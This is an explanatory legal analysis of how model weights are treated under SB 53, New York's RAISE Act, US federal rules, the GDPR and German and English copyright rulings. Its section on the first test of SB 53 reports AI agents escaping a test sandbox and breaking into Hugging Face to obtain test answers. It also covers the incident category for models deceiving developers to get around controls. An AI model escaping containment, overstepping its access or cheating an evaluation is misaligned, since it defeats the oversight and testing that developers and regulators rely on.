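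A developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights by a group planning an attack clearly poses that risk, but this faster duty doesn't apply until the theft leads to an injury, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident before then.

During the bill's passage, the legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in September 2025. Without some limit, a developer might have to report minor incidents, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder. But requiring injury makes little sense for theft, because a warning is most useful while the police might still find the copy, and the government would probably hear about an injury anyway. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue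 in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should report model theft even when no harm has followed. The European Commission already counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, so the example company might have to report a theft to the EU that it could keep from California.

The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which covers any foundation model and includes incidents that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". This protects more employees but doesn't add to what the company must report.

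The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with $200 million in revenue has to report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so.

### The first test, in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They took no frontier model's weights and injured nobody, so only one category of incident could apply. It requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that this happen outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and that it show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought that each element was arguable and that the last was the hardest to meet.

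An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI, which had itself disclosed the break-in, has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the attorney general opened an investigation and that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

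Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have reported anything else. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027.

### What changes when the weights are public

Once the example company posts its weights, they are no longer "unreleased", so the company no longer has to describe how it protects them. The duty still applies to its other unreleased weights, such as those of its next model. Theft of the posted weights also stops being a realistic incident, as it does under the EU AI Act.

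Unauthorised modification is less clear. The MIT licence lets anyone change the weights, so no modification is unauthorised. If the company's licence forbids removing the safeguards, and someone removes them and hurts people with the modified weights, the injury arguably follows from an unauthorised modification that the company must report. A company with a stricter licence would then have more duties than one with a permissive licence, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

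Almost everything else stays the same. Posting weights is a deployment, so by the time the company posts them, it must publish a *transparency report* covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. SB 53 has no exemption like the EU's for open models, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

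In practice the threshold probably excludes most open models. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the same assumption as before, the model would be a frontier model only if it used

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹¹ parameters

for each token, or a fifth of its 2.8 trillion. That would be a lot for a sparse model of its size. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, with a first report due by January 2027.

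### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

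The original version treated weights more strictly. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the incidents that developers would have had to report, including "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. The list comes almost word for word from SB 1047. Developers would have had to report an incident even if it hurt nobody, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the theft of a very capable model could easily do.

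The amendments replaced that list with California's, so developers will have to report a theft to New York, too, only if someone is injured. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts these three states as having enacted such laws. Copying California spares developers from working with three definitions, but it also leaves all three laws without a requirement to report thefts that injure no one.

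The amended New York text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), differs from California's in a few ways that affect weights. The developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the security of weights, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whose rulemaking power Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. The department might use that power to specify what an adequate description of weight security contains. It probably could not also require reports of harmless thefts, because the statute itself defines what counts as an incident.

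Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher. Private parties can't sue under the act, IRMI adds, so a customer whose data leaked with the weights would have to rely on another law.

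### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and no general federal statute requires developers to guard their weights. Closed weights are usually trade secrets, and federal law punishes people who steal them but lets the owner decide how well to protect them. BIS's security conditions for exported weights never took effect in practice, and they ended with 4E091.

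The president's June 2026 order on voluntary testing addresses the narrow risk that weights might leak while the government examines a model. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reports that federal access should come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection".

The administration prefers one national AI policy to a set of state laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a December 2025 executive order, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and required the Commerce Department to evaluate them within 90 days. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal law.

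Congress could override the states directly. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported in June that a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on the final wording, that duty might well include keeping a dangerous model's weights safe. If Congress preempted the state laws without imposing such a duty, it could remove the only US statutory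 duties written specifically about securing weights.

The licensing and review bills of late 2026, such as the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, mainly concern whether a developer may release a model. The power to block a release does little to protect stored weights from theft.

California and New York also provide for a federal rule that doesn't preempt their laws. Each state can designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead.

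### The example model in both states

If the Californian company has customers in New York and more than $500 million in revenue, the dense version of its model is a frontier model in both states.

| What happens | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The company copies its closed weights to Ireland | The framework must cover how it secures them | The same, in detail |
| It opens the model to customers through an API | Transparency report; weights still need protection | The same |
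| A thief copies the closed weights and nobody is hurt | No incident report | No incident report |
| An insider alters the weights and a patient dies as a result | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| The company posts the weights publicly | Transparency report; the security duty ends for that file | The same |

The copy in Ireland needs protection because the duty falls on the model's developer, wherever the file is stored. The nationality of the Indian engineer in San Francisco is irrelevant in both states. Access depends on the company's authorisation, so the framework should stop an American colleague from opening the file without permission.

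## Weights as data: whether they contain what the model was trained on

What model weights contain matters under data-protection and copyright law, but not under the statutes of California and New York. A developer can breach data-protection or copyright law by publishing a file of weights that US export rules do not restrict.

People who call weights "data" may mean that a weights file is data in form, as an exporter would argue to show that it isn't software. Or they may mean that the file still holds some of the text or images the model was trained on. The second claim can be true of one model and false of another, and it doesn't depend on the file's form. A compiled program, for example, is software but may contain a customer's phone number. Classifying weights as software or technology therefore wouldn't answer a privacy complaint or a copyright claim.

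### How a model memorises

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. The model learns only general patterns from most of that text. But if a passage appears many times, training can make each of its tokens so likely that the model reproduces the whole passage. Researchers call this *memorisation*, and they call recovering the passage *extraction*.

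The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of 50 tokens:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

A model that gives every token in the passage a 99 percent chance will produce the passage more often than not, while a model that gives each token a 50 percent chance will almost never produce it. Long exact matches are therefore unlikely to be coincidences.

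A. Feder Cooper and colleagues calculated such probabilities for open-weight models in 2025. They estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most of the other books they tested.

Size alone rules out the idea that a model keeps everything. At about 4 bytes of text per token, the example model's 40 trillion training tokens come to

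(4 × 10¹³) × 4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or 160 terabytes, against 1 terabyte of weights. But a million pages of plain text take up only about 3 gigabytes, so the file has plenty of room for some of it. Whether the weights contain the training data is really a question about a particular song or a particular person.

### Hamburg's answer: no personal data in the model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that language models store no such information.

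The Commissioner's argument starts from tokens, the word fragments a model works with. Instead of storing the name "Mia Müller", a model uses fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learned relationships that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü". The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that person owns or did, which a word fragment doesn't do.

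By the same argument, a phone book would contain no personal data, because it also consists of letters and digits that mean nothing individually. Weights contain personal data if the relationships between the fragments preserve a fact about someone, as they do in a model that reliably completes "Mia Müller's phone number is" with the right digits.

The Commissioner's other argument is that extracting personal data from a model may take disproportionate effort. Under the Court's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate work. Extraction attacks take expertise, and an attacker needs the training data to tell a memorised answer from an invented one. Some attacks might also be illegal in Germany. In 2023, researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, but the Commissioner objected that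 this figure left out their time, their expertise and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

That is a fair point about a hosted chatbot in 2024. It is weaker for open weights, because anyone who has the file can try as many prompts as they like without having to get past a developer's safeguards. Some people can also check an answer without the training data, as Mia Müller could if the answer gave her own phone number.

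If the Commissioner is right, publishing weights does not in itself raise a data-protection question. A company could store a model without having data-protection duties for the file, and people could demand that a chatbot's inputs and outputs be corrected or erased, but not the model. The developer would be responsible for unlawful training, which would not affect other companies that use the model later. The Danish authority took a similar view of what models contain, comparing a model to a statistical report. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) challenges both authorities, arguing that a model that has memorised personal data could itself be personal data, even if the data were already public.

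### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish regulator referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that the answer depends on the model. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even in a format that only machines can read. The opinion is guidance that doesn't bind the courts, but national authorities should take the "utmost account" of it.

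Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if both of these are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

The authority must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the available technology. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as a clone of someone's voice, can't pass this test.

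The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". Suppose the training data mention 300 million people, and each has a one-in-a-million chance that the model memorised something private about them:

(3 × 10⁸) × 10⁻⁶ = 300 people

The risk to each person sounds negligible, but it isn't for the about 300 people whose details others can extract. A strict regulator would probably say the model fails.

The developer has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. The EDPB suggests looking at how the developer filtered personal data out before training, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how the model performed in simulated attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to that attack. The documentation may also cover the ratio of training data to parameters, which for the example model is 80 tokens per parameter. If the records don't support the claim, the authority can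 find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The EDPB accepts that an authority might reach different conclusions about whether a model is anonymous if only employees can use it than if it is open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods to extract data. The same file could therefore be anonymous while the company keeps it internal and become personal data once the company publishes it. Output filters reduce what people can get through queries, but they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

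The law has since moved a little towards developers. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice confirmed that coded data can be personal for an organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that can't identify anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data and stating expressly that developers can rely on their legitimate interests to train AI. The court's approach offers little help to someone who publishes weights containing extractable phone numbers, since any recipient with the skill can extract them.

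### What a developer owes after publishing personal data

If the example model fails the test, posting its weights discloses personal data, and the company needs a legal basis. It can't realistically get consent from everyone mentioned on the web, so it would normally rely on *legitimate interests*. The EDPB breaks this basis into three requirements. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest being pursued.

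Developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, but open release makes the other two requirements, necessity and balancing, harder to meet. A regulator could ask why the company didn't host the model instead, and the company would have to point to something that only open weights provide, such as independent research. The company can also count fewer safeguards in its favour, because only those built in before release, such as replacing real names in the training data with invented ones, protect people in every copy. Sensitive data, such as health records, need a further justification, and the Court has held that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under that stricter rule if the items can't be separated.

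Erasure is even harder. If a woman in Lille finds that the model gives out her home address, the company can delete the page containing it from the training data, but the weights file has no row about her that the company can delete. The company could retrain the model without the page, which would take another 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Or it could try *unlearning*, further training meant to suppress particular information, which takes far less computation but is less certain to work. While the model is hosted, a filter can block the address in the meantime.

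Once the weights are public, the company can fix only its own copy. Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about an erasure request, but not to get the copies back. If people downloaded the weights anonymously, the company may only be able to post a notice on the model's page.

Authorities can go further than individuals. Where the training was unlawful, they can impose a fine, order the developer to delete part or all of the dataset, or order it to delete the model itself, if that is proportionate. An order against the Californian company wouldn't reach the firm in Lyon, which runs its own copy and answers for its own processing. But the EDPB expects a firm in that position to have checked that the developer didn't build the model unlawfully, by looking at where the data came from and whether a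 court or regulator has found an infringement. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, a law firm's comparison of the German positions, describes this kind of check as a considerable effort. (Someone who runs the model at home for purely personal purposes is outside the GDPR altogether.)

The GDPR also restricts exports of personal data, regardless of the model's capability. If the weights contain personal data, sending the closed file from the Irish data centre to a company in Singapore is a transfer to a third country. It needs a safeguard such as standard contract terms, unless the European Commission has found Singapore's data protection adequate.

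### Song lyrics in Munich

In copyright law, the question is whether the weights contain a copy of a work. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over well-known song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

In GEMA v OpenAI, heard by the Munich Regional Court, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, ChatGPT produced them in response to prompts as simple as a request for a song's refrain, and the court thought the texts were too long and complex for it to have produced them by coincidence. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. GEMA didn't have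 to show where in the file the lyrics were or how memorisation works.

OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to the copies made while preparing training data but not to what remained in the model. On this view, a memorised lyric no longer serves any analysis. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100 percent.

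In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court stretched "reproduction" to cover an accidental side effect of training, and that this undermines the mining exception. The objection about the mining exception has some force, because a developer can't know in advance exactly what a model will memorise. The objection about accidental copying is less convincing, since people can infringe copyright without meaning to. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* defends the result, arguing that the reproduction right applies whatever the technology and has long covered compressed files and thumbnails. On that reasoning, parameters that yield a song are no different in principle from the bits on a hard drive.

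The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, an American music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that it again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction outside the mining exception, this time for six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still holds a copy. It also found that offering the model communicated the songs to the public. That finding seems to apply to a publicly downloadable model at least as well as to a hosted service. These are only two rulings from one regional court, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending before the Munich Higher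 Regional Court.

### Photographs in London

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model outside the United Kingdom, so Getty couldn't win a claim over the training itself. It relied instead on *secondary infringement*, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

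Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy must contain a copy at some point. She accepted that training on the photographs had altered the weights but found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The Freelance describes the Munich court as directly contradicting this, but the two courts had different evidence and different legal questions before them. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that the model stored copies of its pictures. GEMA did claim this about its lyrics, and had outputs to support it. The works differ too, since thousands of websites repeat the words of a famous song, while most agency photographs appear in few places. A judge could consistently hold that a language model contains a particular lyric and that an image model doesn't contain a particular photograph.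 The Munich court had to decide whether memorisation was a reproduction, and the London court had to decide whether something that stores no copy could still be an infringing copy.

IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that in December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that last question. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that no UK court had considered it before and that Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file. If Getty's reading prevails, weights trained abroad without permission could be infringing copies in Britain even if nobody can extract a picture from them, so this kind of claim would no longer depend on memorisation.

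Taylor Wessing (2026) points out the odd consequence that, if Getty wins, Stability could avoid liability by keeping its model closed. Downloading a model in Britain involves importing its weights, but when people use it on a website, the weights stay on servers abroad. Liability would therefore cover the downloadable version and presumably not the hosted one.

In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by authors and decided in 2025, the judge didn't analyse whether the weights were copies. He considered memorisation only as a risk that the model's output might compete with the books. The Court of Justice may provide an answer for the whole EU, because a Hungarian court referred a dispute between a publisher and Google to it in 2025. Part of the dispute is whether training a chatbot reproduces the articles it learns from. The Court's interpretation binds German judges but not English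 ones.

### The US rule on bulk personal data

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, but since 8 April 2025 a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has barred Americans from selling certain personal data to "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela). The rule also covers transactions with *covered persons*, such as companies based in those countries or at least half owned by owners there.

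The rule applies to sensitive data about Americans in bulk, which means data on more than 100 people for genomic data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for linked identifiers such as names with passport numbers. The data count "in any format", even if anonymised or encrypted. A developer therefore can't avoid the rule by removing names, though it might hope to avoid the GDPR that way.

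The rule doesn't mention weights, but one of its examples concerns a trained model. In it, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data. The chatbot can reproduce those data when prompted, though that isn't its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. Under the rule, this is a prohibited sale of data, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to obtain the training data. The example was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) in February 2026.

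In a second example, an online gambling company trains an algorithm on users' identifiers to find impulsive people for its advertising. The algorithm can reveal the raw identifiers, and a US subsidiary of a company in a country of concern licenses it so that its parent can extract them. The Justice Department treats the subsidiary's deal with its parent as an evasion of the rule.

A model trained on sensitive data can fall under the rule if it can disclose enough of that data and its developer should know this, but training on the data isn't enough on its own. A hospital's model that learned to spot tumours from 50,000 scans but can't reproduce anyone's record doesn't fit either example. A model that has memorised 40 patients' records is below the threshold for health data.

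The chatbot example goes further than BIS's cloud opinions because it covers a foreign customer who receives only a subscription. But the rule treats anyone inside the United States as a US person unless the Attorney General has designated them individually. The Indian engineer in San Francisco can open the example model's file, and under this rule a Chinese colleague in the same office could too.

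The rule does not clearly cover open release. Its main prohibition covers selling data, licensing access to them and "similar commercial transactions". In another example, an American researcher shares bulk genetic data with a co-author in a country of concern. This isn't a prohibited sale because no money or other valuable consideration changes hands. Publishing free weights on a public website seems closer to this example than to selling a subscription. A company that publishes a model to win hosting customers is less clearly outside the prohibition, although strangers who download the file pay it nothing.

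The rule also excludes data that are already lawfully available to the public, including in open-access repositories, so a model that has memorised only public web pages should fall outside the rule. The exclusion probably wouldn't apply if a company were the first to post confidential medical records, inside a weights file, because the records weren't lawfully public before then. A separate exemption for "informational materials" covers expressive works such as films and publications but not technical and functional data, so weights probably wouldn't qualify.

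An American company that sells such data to a foreign buyer outside the countries of concern must make the buyer promise not to resell them to a covered person. If the example company charges for downloads and the model can disclose bulk health data, it would have to put that promise in its licence. The restriction could mean that the weights no longer count as published under section 734.7 of the EAR, so complying with the data rule could make them subject to the EAR again.

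### When publishing is the breach

A hypothetical version of the example model has memorised some song lyrics, the addresses of a few private individuals in Europe, and the health records of 12,000 Americans from a careless hospital's files.

| Law | The company hosts the model abroad for paying customers | The company posts the weights for free |
|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Ordinarily no export | Outside the rules once published |
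| GDPR | Applies; the company can filter answers and correct the model | Applies; the company needs a basis for disclosing the data and can't recall copies |
| German copyright, as the Munich court reads it | Infringement through the lyrics in answers and probably through offering the model | Probably infringement through the release, and through copies stored in Germany |
| English secondary infringement, if Getty's reading prevails | Probably none, because the weights stay abroad | Possible, because people import the weights |
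| US bulk data rule | Prohibited if covered persons can subscribe and the company should know of the risk | Probably not a sale of data |

In the last row the free release comes off better than the paid service, so the data label doesn't always count against openness. In the three rows above it, the developer's position gets worse when it publishes. Publication ends US export control, but privacy and copyright belong to other people, who don't lose their rights because a company has given the file away. Nor does a permissive licence help, since the company can't license lyrics it doesn't own. (The AI Act's copyright policy and training summary, which open developers still owe, make it easier for those people to find out what the company used.)

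Liability can also extend to those who copy the published file. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German university that mirrors it for its students may have made its own copy of the songs.
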